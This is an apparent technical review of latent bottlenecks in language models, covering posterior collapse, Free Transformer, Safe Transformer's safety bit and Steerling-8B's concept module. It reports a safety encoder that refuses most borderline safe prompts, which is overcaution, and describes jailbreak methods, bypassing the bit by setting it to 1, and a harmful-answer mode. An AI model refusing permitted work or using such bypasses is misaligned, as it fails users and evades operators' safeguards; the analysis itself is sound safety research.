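Here p(z|x) is the correct distribution over z for a text x, given the decoder. If the decoder doesn't use z, this distribution is the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. If the decoder uses z, the correct distribution is usually complicated and the encoder only approximates it, so the second term adds to the loss. When the decoder can model the text without z, not using z therefore gives a lower loss, even with perfect optimisation. This is the posterior collapse that affected early text models, so called because the encoder's distribution, an approximate posterior, becomes the same as the prior.

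Previous tokens can quickly make a latent variable redundant. For example, let z be a coin flip, 0 or 1, and let each token equal z with probability 0.9. If z is 1, someone who knows z predicts a 1 with probability 0.9 every time. Someone who doesn't know z starts at 0.5, but reaches 0.82 after seeing one 1 and 0.89 after seeing two. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) describes collapse as a case where z is nearly useless for predicting a token once the previous tokens are known.

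Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data generated from a hidden yes-or-no variable plus noise. An observation contained 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model trained with the standard loss reproduced the data almost perfectly, but its R was only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to keep R at 0.5 nats, R reached 0.4999 nats, and the model matched the data equally well and recovered the hidden variable's two groups.

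Collapse can also begin because the encoder's output is close to noise early in training, so the decoder first learns to ignore it. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) found that the encoder fails to keep up with a target that changes as the decoder learns, and that correcting this avoided collapse in their experiments. The two explanations are compatible, because better training can help only where z offers an advantage.

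### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to weaken the decoder. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues documented collapse in text models in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). To prevent it, they randomly replaced some of the previous words with a blank marker and raised the KL penalty gradually from zero during training. Without these two measures, R reliably fell to zero. The table shows their results on newspaper sentences in nats per sentence, where the total loss is the prediction loss plus the penalty.

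| Decoder | Loss without z | Total loss with z | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Receives no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

With the previous words available, z lowered the prediction loss by 1 nat and cost 2. Without them it lowered the loss by 25 nats and cost 15, so it was clearly worth using. But the total of 125 is still far worse than the 100 of an ordinary model that ignores z. (The figures with z are upper bounds, so its true loss may be somewhat lower.)

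A partial restriction can be more selective, because the designer can influence what z represents by choosing what the decoder cannot get elsewhere. Chen and colleagues let an image decoder receive only a small window of nearby pixels. The decoder can predict textures from this window, but not an object's overall shape, so information about the shape has to go through z. This is the only one of the remedies that limits the information the decoder can get without z.

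The second remedy, free bits, leaves the decoder unchanged and lets z carry some information without an added penalty. In *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), Kingma, Salimans and colleagues replaced the KL penalty for each group of latent variables with the larger of the penalty and a threshold λ. Reducing the KL below λ doesn't lower the loss, so the encoder has no incentive to do so. In their image models, thresholds between 0.125 and 2 nats helped. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) goes further and restricts the encoder so that its distribution always differs from the prior by a minimum amount.

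Neither method guarantees that z is informative, because R is only an upper bound on I(X;Z). If an encoder produced the same unusual value of z for every text, R would be positive even though z contained no information about the text.

Discrete codes, the third remedy, make the KL penalty constant. In van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu's *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), the model replaces the encoder's output with the nearest vector from a table of K entries, much as a codebook layer does with k = 1. If the prior gives every entry the same probability, the penalty is log K whichever entry is chosen. With 512 entries it is 9 bits, so leaving the code unused doesn't reduce it.

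Van den Oord and colleagues tested this on video game frames with a strong decoder that generates each pixel using the previous ones, a combination that typically causes collapse. They encoded each frame as three codes, or 27 bits in total. The reconstructed frames kept much of the room's layout, while the decoder filled in the textures. In a speech model, people could hear the same words in the reconstructed audio, but with different intonation. Neither model was trained with labels for its codes.

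Discrete codes can also fail through codebook collapse, in which the encoder uses only a few entries of the table. In one of Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks, only 11 of 10,000 codes were active in testing. *NSVQ* (2026) is an attempt to reduce codebook collapse.

### The Free Transformer

Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, combined discrete codes with free bits in a modern language model, the Free Transformer. It has one 16-bit latent code per token, so each code has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. The codes enter halfway up the stack, at layer 17 of 32 in the larger model. A linear layer turns each code into a vector R, and the next attention module computes its queries from the hidden state X alone and its keys and values from X + R. Attention compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each value gets.

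During training, the encoder reuses the lower half of the model and adds one layer. This layer can read the whole text, including tokens the decoder has yet to predict. It outputs a probability for each of the code's 16 bits, and the model samples the bits from these probabilities. When the model writes new text, it skips the encoder and draws every code at random, with all values equally likely. It still runs the encoder on the user's prompt, so the codes there fit the words. The extra layer increases computation and memory by 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 3.1% for one with 8 billion.

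The penalty, averaged over the T tokens of a text, is

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, KLₜ − κ)

A token's code can therefore differ from the prior by up to κ without penalty. Each code can hold 16 bits, but training pushes the information it carries down towards κ.

Fleuret tested what the codes store by training a small model on 64-character strings of underscores, with one letter repeated eight times in a row at a random position. Each character then has a 1-in-16 chance of turning into an exclamation mark. The prompt gives the letter but not its position. Specifying the position takes 5.8 bits, and specifying which characters became exclamation marks takes about 22 more.

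With a threshold of 1/64 bit per token, or about 1 bit for the string, the model behaved like an ordinary one. At 1/8 bit per token, or about 8 bits in total, the codes stored the position of the letters. Strings generated from the same codes then had the letters in nearly the same place, which shows that the output depended on the codes. At 1 bit per token, the codes also stored the exclamation marks. At 8 bits per token, they described the entire string, and generation failed. The decoder had learned to copy from the encoder's codes, so when it was given random codes, it scattered the letter across the string.

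The same failure occurred in both large models when Fleuret allowed 4 bits per token. Their training loss collapsed, but so did their benchmark scores. Thresholds of up to 2 bits did not cause this failure. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 2.6 bits per token, so 4 bits are enough to pass every next token to the decoder. When a latent variable is computed from the target tokens during training, the upper limit on its information is thus as important as the lower one.

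For the longest run, Fleuret trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and set the threshold at half a bit. The table shows eight of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Free Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2% | 62.3% |
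| CommonsenseQA | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 47.3% | 46.3% |

Eight of the 16 scores rose, and the other eight stayed level or fell by no more than about a point. The gains in programming, mathematics and general knowledge also appear in averages over the last third of training, so they are less likely to reflect a lucky final measurement. Fleuret had tuned the training settings for the ordinary model, which if anything favours it. Still, some gains are small in absolute terms. On HumanEval+, the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 49 out of 164. Scores varied more in shorter runs on 200 billion tokens, where CommonsenseQA fell from 35.6% to 29.2% with a quarter of a bit but rose to 45.0% with half a bit.

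The training loss suggests that the large models got little information from their codes. Raising the threshold from a quarter of a bit to 2 bits lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token. If the extra 1.75 bits had all helped to predict the text, the loss could have fallen by as much as 1.2 nats per token. A benchmark gain doesn't show how much the output depends on the codes, since training with an encoder may also change the rest of the model. A direct test would change the prompt while holding the codes fixed, or the reverse, but Fleuret reports such a test only for the small model.

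The hidden state X continues through the upper layers with or without the codes, so information from all the text so far can reach the output without passing through them. Fleuret wanted to generate better text and gave the 65,536 values no meanings, so this was not a flaw in that work. But Feng and colleagues built their safety bit on the same architecture, so information can bypass that bit too.

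## Safe Transformer and its explicit safety bit

Safe Transformer, which Feng and colleagues published in March 2026, adds a safety bit (1 for help, 0 for refusal) to the Free Transformer's design. The bit and a random code sit in a module between the lower and upper layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Feng and colleagues call this module an information bottleneck and present the bit as both a readable safety decision and a switch for the model's behaviour. The bit works very well as a switch, but nearly all the content of a helpful answer bypasses it.

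### One prompt through the model

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. The lower layers turn its tokens into hidden states. An encoder reads these hidden states at all positions at once, and a small network converts the encoder's output into a safety score for each position. To get a single score for the prompt, Feng and colleagues tried both taking the last token's score and averaging over all positions. The safety bit s is 1 if the single score is above zero and 0 otherwise. For this prompt it is 0, because the encoder responds to the word "kill".

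The model copies s to every position, including those of the answer it has not yet written, and draws a random code u for each position. Another small network turns s and u into a vector r. A cross-attention module then takes its queries from the hidden states h and its keys and values from the vectors r. The upper layers process the result, and the model writes its answer token by token with the same bit and codes. In this case the answer is a stock refusal.

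Unlike Fleuret's model, Safe Transformer keeps the hidden state out of the keys and values, and its codes are random even at the prompt's positions. The upper layers' new source of information is therefore one meaningful bit plus noise, so the module looks like a very strict cut.

### Two stages of training

The first stage trains the encoder on 36,000 prompts without answers and leaves the original model unchanged. Half the prompts are everyday instructions, labelled safe. The other half come from a safety dataset, and Feng and colleagues labelled them unsafe because each had drawn at least one unsafe response. On prompts held back for testing, the average score was about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones. A score of −14 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million that the prompt is safe.

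These scores overstate how well the encoder recognizes harmful requests. The harmful and harmless halves of the data come from different collections, so the encoder can separate them by topic or vocabulary without learning what makes a request harmful. Few everyday instructions mention killing or weapons, and the training set has no large group of harmless prompts that do.

The second stage trains the upper layers to respond to the bit. Feng and colleagues freeze the encoder and use 9,000 of the everyday instructions twice each, once with s = 1 and a helpful answer, and once with s = 0 and one of twelve stock refusals, such as "I must decline this request." They train the network that produces r, along with small add-ons to the upper layers' attention weights, on these 18,000 examples. The loss is the usual one for predicting the answer's tokens.

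The first training stage does little to make the codes u carry semantic content, though Feng and colleagues say they do. One term of its loss trains the model to predict safety labels correctly and the other pulls the codes towards a uniform distribution, so neither directly trains the codes to describe the prompt. The encoder is then frozen, so it can't learn to do this later.

### Why paired answers make the bit useful

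Ordinary safety training would pair harmless prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. A bit S that labels the prompts would add no information, because the prompt X alone determines which kind of answer should follow. If B is the kind of answer, help or refusal, then H(B|X) = 0 and so I(B;S|X) = 0. The generator could ignore the bit and reach the same loss, just as early text models ignored their latent variables.

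With paired answers the prompt no longer settles the matter. Each instruction leads to help half the time and to refusal half the time, so H(B|X) is 1 bit. The safety bit removes this uncertainty completely:

I(B;S|X) = H(B|X) − H(B|X,S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A generator that ignores s can at best give each kind of answer a probability of 50%, which adds 1 bit (0.69 nats) to its loss on every example. The prompt's hidden states are identical in both copies, so they can't supply the missing bit. Training on this data therefore rewards the generator for using s, even though it has other sources of information. An accurate safety label alone would not do this.

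The safety bit helps predict the text mostly at the start of the answer. Once an answer begins "I cannot", any language model can predict that a refusal will follow, so training does little to make the model keep using the bit. Flipping the bit halfway through an answer could test this.

The method works for other variables too. If every prompt has k equally common kinds of answer, a variable that identifies the kind carries log₂ k bits of information. Feng and colleagues suggest using pairs to build switches for programming language, natural language, persona or formality.

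The variable's meaning also depends on the training pairs. In *MOSAIC* (2026), learned control tokens stand for categories of forbidden request, and a frozen language model should give a fixed refusal only to requests in the active categories. Training could easily teach the model to refuse whenever a control token is present, so *MOSAIC* adds benign requests and penalises the model if the tokens change its predictions for them. Safe Transformer has no such examples, and its pairs teach the model to refuse every request when s is 0, which is the behaviour *MOSAIC* tries to prevent.

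### Results on borderline prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) shows how well the encoder sets the bit. It has 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, with 25 in each of ten groups. Some use a word with two meanings, some ask about violence in video games, and others ask for the definition of a crime. Another 200 prompts are safe prompts made unsafe by a small edit, such as replacing the Python process with a person. A model that responds to single words will fail on one set or the other.

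The table shows Safe Transformer's results. The last column gives the mutual information between refusal and the prompts' true labels, which can be calculated from the two percentages if every answer that does not comply counts as a refusal. A perfect classifier would score 0.99 bits.

| Setting | Complies with safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts | Information about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 94.8% | 42.0% | 0.15 bits |
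| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% | 0.14 bits |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Bit set by the encoder | 32% | 99.5% | 0.16 bits |

The first three rows are good evidence that the switch works. Setting the bit to 0 makes the model refuse every prompt, and setting it to 1 nearly restores the original model's behaviour.

The encoder is much less reliable. It leads the model to refuse about 170 of the 250 safe prompts, including the one about the Python process. Röttger and colleagues attribute this kind of error to overfitting to particular words. Safe Transformer does worse than the worst model in their tests, a 2023 version of Llama 2 with its original system prompt, which fully or partly refused 59.6% of the safe prompts. Although Safe Transformer errs towards refusing and the original model towards helping, the last column shows that Safe Transformer's refusals separate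 safe from unsafe prompts hardly better than the original's do.

Better training data might fix much of this. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to begin each answer with a token that marks it as a refusal or a response. Adding harmless prompts that resemble those the model should refuse improved the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, even with only one such prompt for every ten refusals in the training data. Feng and colleagues likewise expect more varied data to make their encoder more accurate.

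### Attacks and lost abilities

Feng and colleagues also measured how often harmful questions got harmful answers. They asked 1,250 questions from three collections, each in four ways: directly, with a request to reason in steps, inside a staged conversation, and with extra text at the end. Their control is the same Llama model fine-tuned on the 9,000 helpful answers without the new module. The table uses the version of Safe Transformer that averages the safety score over the prompt.

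| Attack success | Original model | Fine-tuned control | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, average | 27.3% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| DangerousQA, average | 17.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| CatQA, average | 28.1% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| All three | 24.1% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| AdversarialQA with extra text at the end | 29.6% | 5.8% | 18.6% |

This is a large improvement, but these collections contain only harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would have a 0% attack success rate. Feng and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck protects the model from manipulation through reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the encoder marks almost anything resembling its unsafe training prompts as unsafe, which would produce both the low attack success and the many mistaken refusals on XSTest.

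The last row shows what happens when the encoder fails. According to Feng and colleagues, AdversarialQA differs from the training prompts, and the extra text shifts the safety score further. If the model with its bit at 1 is about as vulnerable as the original, the encoder must have set the bit to 1 for roughly two thirds of these prompts. The fine-tuned control, which has no safety bit, resisted this attack better.

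The new module also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned control | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.0% | 73.0% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 44.8% | 45.7% | 40.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.2% | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.1% | 33.6% | 24.0% |

Safe Transformer lost a third of its correct answers in mathematics, a drop of 12 points. Feng and colleagues offer two explanations. The training data contain no mathematics, and the module may remove some of what the model needs for step-by-step calculation. The control learned from the same helpful answers and lost only 2.5 points, so the lack of mathematics in those answers probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the drop. The rest must come from the module, the added refusals or both. The random codes may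 be one cause, since they disturb the hidden states at every position and a calculation can fail at any step.

### What reaches the answer without passing through the bit

If the module were a cut, the upper layers would receive only s and u. The codes are independent of the prompt, so every prompt with the same bit would get the same distribution of answers, whether the question was about France or photosynthesis. The model would score about 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options.

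It scored 41.7%, so the content of the prompt must arrive through the hidden states. In a standard transformer, h stays in the running sum and reaches the upper layers regardless of what r contains. Even without that path, h would determine how much weight each r receives, through the queries. In the terms used for other designs, the bit is a side input, with the hidden state as a very wide bypass.

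An experiment by Feng and colleagues confirms that the codes affect wording, much as ordinary random sampling does, but do not carry the content. They kept the bit at 1 and answered the same prompts with ten different draws of u, always picking the most likely token. A request for three health tips produced nine different answers, and a request to describe photosynthesis produced six. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave the same answer all ten times.

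Information about safety also bypasses the bit. With s fixed at 1, the model refused 39% of the unsafe XSTest prompts but complied with all but 4.8% of the safe ones. The bit was the same for both groups and the codes were random, so the difference must have come through the hidden states. These refusals carry 0.14 bits of information about whether a prompt is safe, nearly as much as the 0.16 bits when the encoder sets the safety bit.

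This is unsurprising, because the encoder calculates the bit from hidden states that then continue to higher layers. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, studied hidden states in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. In its deeper layers, safe prompts separated clearly from unsafe ones, and requests the model would refuse separated clearly from those it would answer. These two distinctions lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so a model can represent a prompt as unsafe and still comply.

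The second training stage did not remove this bypass. It used only harmless prompts, so the model was never trained on a harmful prompt paired with s = 1, and it kept the original model's tendency to refuse some harmful prompts. This tendency is useful as a second line of defence, but it means that s = 1 doesn't guarantee the model will help.

The safety bit is far more informative when it is 0 than when it is 1. When it is 0, the model produces one of a few stock sentences that contain almost nothing about the prompt, so the bit accounts for nearly everything in the output. When it is 1, we can infer only that the model will probably answer the way the original model would.

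### Data or architecture

Similar training data can produce a switch without any new module. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on about 11,000 safety-related prompts. Each prompt had three answers written by the model itself: a constructive one, a harmful one meant for internal testing, and a refusal. A random string in the system prompt (the hidden instructions before the user's text) indicated which kind to give. They used the standard architecture and loss.

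Averaged over five English test sets, the string for constructive answers produced the intended behaviour 95.8% of the time, and the string for refusals 88.6%. Si and colleagues also tried to switch off the model's caution, which Feng and colleagues did not. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the string for harmful answers produced them 71% of the time. Pairing harmful prompts with harmful answers thus lets the variable control more of the behaviour, but it also creates a mode that an operator has to prevent others from using. By contrast, setting Safe Transformer's bit to 1 allows little that the original Llama model would not already do.

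On XSTest, the refusal string worked for 84% of prompts, compared with 100% for Safe Transformer's bit. The module may explain part of this gap, since it supplies the bit again at every position and step. But the two models differ in size and in their refusals, and Si and colleagues mixed nearly 40,000 ordinary conversations into their training data. Feng and colleagues' control doesn't settle the question either, because it was trained only on helpful answers. The missing comparison is the same Llama model trained on all 18,000 examples, with a word in the prompt in place of the module.

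The available evidence suggests that the generator uses the safety bit almost entirely because of the paired answers in its training data, which also work in a model with no bottleneck. The architecture cannot force the generator to use the bit, because information can bypass it through the hidden states. The architecture does guarantee that the bit is always 0 or 1, which prevents the leakage that affects continuous concept values. It also guarantees that the upper layers receive the same value an operator reads, which is not true of a probe.

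Jain and colleagues train their refusal tokens without pairs. Each training prompt has a single answer, so the token adds information mainly where the prompt leaves doubt about whether to refuse. The model still learns to associate the refusal token strongly with refusals, though Jain and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. An operator can read the token's probability and choose the threshold for using it.

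### A separate classifier with stock refusals

A much simpler system could put Feng and colleagues' encoder in front of the unmodified Llama model. If the encoder outputs 0, the system returns one of the twelve refusals, and if it outputs 1, Llama answers as usual. The encoder would make the same mistakes, so the results on XSTest should be almost identical, at about 32% compliance with safe prompts and more than 99% refusal of unsafe ones. Llama would keep its 36.1% in mathematics as long as the encoder passed the problems as safe. The system would also be a true cut for refusals, since no generator would run when the bit is 0.

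A better classifier would improve on this considerably. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. On XSTest, it flagged 4.0% of safe prompts as unsafe and missed 4.5% of unsafe ones. If its errors were independent of Llama's, the two together would comply with about 91% of the safe prompts and refuse about 97% of the unsafe ones.

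That classifier is eight times the size of the model it would protect, although it needs only 70 milliseconds per prompt on a fast graphics processor. Setting the safety bit accurately is hard wherever the bit is located, and the classifier's XSTest results understate the difficulty. On a test set from the same source as its training data, it missed 13.4% of unsafe prompts. On AEGIS2.0, another test set, it flagged 40% of the safe ones, perhaps partly because the datasets define harm differently.

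An internal switch has an advantage when a stock sentence isn't enough. Han and colleagues trained a second set of weights to produce refusals that include an explanation, and they use probes to decide when to add these weights to the output layer. When the probes detect no danger, the original model answers unchanged. The method reduced harmful outputs by more than 80% while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Safe Transformer could have learned such refusals, but its training data contain only the twelve templates.

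### A bit that judges the prompt

Safe Transformer's encoder sets the safety bit before the model generates any text, and the bit doesn't change afterwards. If a harmless-looking prompt leads to a dangerous answer, the bit is still 1. An operator can therefore use it to see how the encoder classified the request, but not to assess the text the model generated.

Han and colleagues partly address this problem by predicting both whether the instruction is harmful and whether the model is about to comply. They multiply the two probabilities, so a harmful request that the model would refuse anyway doesn't trigger the switch. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, go further and add a classification token that covers the prompt and the answer so far. The model updates the token's classification at each step and uses it to steer what it generates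 next. According to the paper's project page, attack success fell from 93% to less than 1% in several settings, with less than 20% extra computation.

Feng and colleagues list the mistaken refusals and the loss of ability as limitations. They tested only one model, with about a billion parameters, so they don't know how the method behaves at larger sizes. They also point out that anyone who can set the bit to 1 can bypass the safety decision. Setting the bit requires access to the model's internals, which an operator can restrict on a server but not after publishing the weights.

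## How Steerling-8B routes predictions through concepts

Safe Transformer's bit predicts whether an answer will be a refusal, but not what a helpful answer will contain. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 33,732 labelled concepts to describe that content. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released it in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head, so no later layer can bring in information from other positions.

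*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that cut the direct path from the hidden state to the output. The released model restores this path through a residual term, which determines how much the concepts restrict the output.

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with a mask marker, and the model learns to predict the originals from the tokens that remain. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. It works in blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can attend to every token in its own block and in all earlier blocks.

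Guide Labs chose this type of model partly because concepts usually span phrases rather than single tokens. The model also learns in training to represent a missing word with a mask, which helps measure how much each word of a prompt matters. The concept module doesn't depend on this choice, and Guide Labs also tested it in ordinary next-token models.

### Labelling text with 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so it built one with an automated system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "fishing techniques". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

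Atlas then turned each unique tag into a vector representing its meaning and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong in the same cluster. Mistral Small scored the clusters for coherence, and Atlas discarded about 17,000 of them. Mistral Small named and described the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment.

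A smaller model learned to assign these labels from 2.3 million of the chunks, then labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Each label shows that a concept appears somewhere in the chunk, but not which tokens express it.

The labels are fairly loose. A language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, and Guide Labs counted a 2 as a success because a 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Labels derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, while those the smaller model predicted for new chunks averaged 2.94. Human ratings on matched samples were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's.

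Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in its chunks, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second round, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for the names of related concepts. This is good evidence that many of the names describe patterns in the text, but it doesn't show that the matching variables in Steerling-8B measure those patterns, because the words came from the labelled corpus rather than from the model.

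### A sum of three parts

At each token position, the last transformer layer produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h straight to the output head. Steerling-8B first uses h to compute an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept. Each concept also has a learned vector, and the module adds up these vectors in proportion to their activations:

k = Σ aᵢKᵢ, for the labelled concepts

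u = Σ bⱼUⱼ, for the unlabelled concepts

ε = h − k − u, the residual term

h′ = k + u + ε

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are activations, and Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the concepts' vectors. The output head receives h′.

The unlabelled channel contains 101,196 concepts, three times as many as there are labelled ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them afterwards by projecting their vectors onto the vocabulary, which shows the words each concept makes more likely. A name found this way is a hypothesis, as it is for the codes in a codebook model.

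In the final version, only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones enter the sum at each position. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all the unlabelled vectors from the same 256 basic vectors, so u can vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions.

The output head is linear. If W_y is its weight vector for token y, the token's logit splits into three parts:

logit_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

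Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and h = (3, 2). The labelled concept "legal text" has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so k = (1.8, 0). An unlabelled concept has the vector (1, 2) and an activation of 0.5, so u = (0.5, 1). That leaves ε = (0.7, 1). If the head's weights are (2, 1) for "court" and (−1, 2) for "ball", the logits split as follows.

| Token | From k | From u | From ε | Logit |
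|---|---|---|---|---|
| "court" | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| "ball" | −1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 5.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 |

The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, so the concept "legal text" accounts for exactly 5.4 of the 7 logit points by which "court" leads "ball".

### Four losses

The first loss is the usual prediction loss for a masked diffusion model, calculated from h′.

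The concept loss has to work with labels for whole chunks. If a concept's activation at token t is a_t, the model's probability that the concept appears in the chunk is

1 − Π (1 − a_t)

where the product runs over the masked tokens. The loss compares this probability with the label. Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. But 100 tokens with an activation of only 0.02 each give 0.87. The concept loss thus leaves the model free to decide where in the chunk a concept is active and how strongly, even though these activations determine its contribution to each logit.

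The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to supply whatever the labels leave out. It is the squared distance between u and h − k\*, where k\* is the labelled sum calculated from the true labels. If u matches this target and the model predicts the labels correctly, ε is zero. However, this loss shrinks ε by moving its contents into the unlabelled concepts, which doesn't make those contents easier to interpret.

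The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u, to discourage the unlabelled concepts from repeating the labelled ones. Like the covariance penalty for single cells, it can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, suppose one of the numbers in k is c, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and one of the numbers in u is c². The averages of c and c × c² = c³ are both 0, so the covariance is zero even though c determines c² completely. Knowing c² also reveals whether c is zero, which is 0.92 bits of information about c.

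Guide Labs chose a linear penalty because the output head is linear. If k and u are uncorrelated, their contributions to a logit don't rise and fall together. That is true in this example, but information that a linear test misses can still affect the choice among many tokens, as with CB-LLM's unlabelled neurons. The penalty also didn't apply directly to ε at first. Guide Labs added a second penalty, on the covariance between k and ε, during mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run.

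### Substituting true labels and dropping the residual term

At the start of training, the module always uses k\* in place of k, so that the output head learns from true labels, as in independently trained concept bottleneck classifiers. The rate of substitution falls to half during the main run and to zero by the end of mid-training, because the model has no true labels when it generates text.

In a small-scale test, Guide Labs let the rate fall to zero during the main run instead. Predictions were no worse, but the concepts' vectors matched their names less well. A language model rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at half.

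The unlabelled concepts have no true labels, so the module substitutes h − k\* for their part. When it makes both substitutions, the two parts add up to k\* + (h − k\*) = h, whatever the labels are. Substituting true labels in a classifier removes all other information from the label predictor's input, but the combined substitution used at the start of Steerling-8B's training keeps all the information in h.

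Training also applies dropout to ε, randomly deleting some of it at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training. This encourages the model to make predictions that don't rely on ε.

### With the residual term, nothing is filtered out

Dropout stops when training ends, and the definition of ε then gives

h′ = k + u + (h − k − u) = h

The output head receives exactly the hidden state that an ordinary model would pass to it. Even if the activations were random numbers, ε would make up the difference and every logit would stay the same. If the module in the example failed to detect "legal text", k would be (0, 0) and the residual term would become (2.5, 1). The logit of "court" would still be 8.0, but 6.0 of it would now come from ε.

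During normal generation, Steerling-8B's concept module works like a readout and doesn't limit information, because removing it wouldn't change any output. The residual term can carry anything in the hidden state around the module, so the bound on unmonitored information is as loose as in a standard transformer.

The module influences the hidden states that the model learns to produce. The concept loss trains the transformer to make the concepts detectable, and dropout favours hidden states that k and u can reproduce. But neither prevents the hidden states from carrying other information to the output.

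An intervention also has to stop ε from cancelling it. If someone sets "legal text" to 0 and the module recalculates ε, the logits don't change. If ε stays at its old value of (0.7, 1), the logit of "court" falls from 8.0 to 4.4, losing the 3.6 points that the concept contributed.

### What happened without the residual term

Leaving ε out would force every prediction through k and u. Guide Labs tested this by training a model with about 1.5 billion parameters (which it calls the 1B scale) with and without ε. Without ε, the loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing scores 25% because each HellaSwag question has four options, so leaving ε out removed nearly half of the model's lead over guessing. Guide Labs kept ε because the drop in performance was large and might have grown at larger sizes.

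Some of the drop in performance may come from the way Guide Labs built the unlabelled channel. In both versions, u could vary in only 256 of the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, and the prediction loss did not train the part of the network that computes u. These restrictions matter much less when ε can supply what u misses. In a separate test that kept ε, giving each unlabelled concept an unrestricted vector raised the concepts' share of the logits from about 80% to 90%. Ismail and colleagues, whose published design had no residual term, found that models with and without a concept module had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. Their models and training differed from those in the 1B test, so the results are hard to compare, but a strict bottleneck might reduce performance less than that test suggests.

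The output would still depend partly on u, which is not readable. Even the labelled concepts could carry a lot of information besides their meanings, because a choice of 32 concepts out of 33,732 can convey up to 364 bits, while picking the next token takes fewer than 17.

The finished model seems to rely on ε less than the 1B test might suggest. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing ε after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since the finished model was trained with ε available and also with parts of it missing. Choosing among a few fixed answers also takes much less information than writing text. A more informative test of the labelled concepts would remove u as well.

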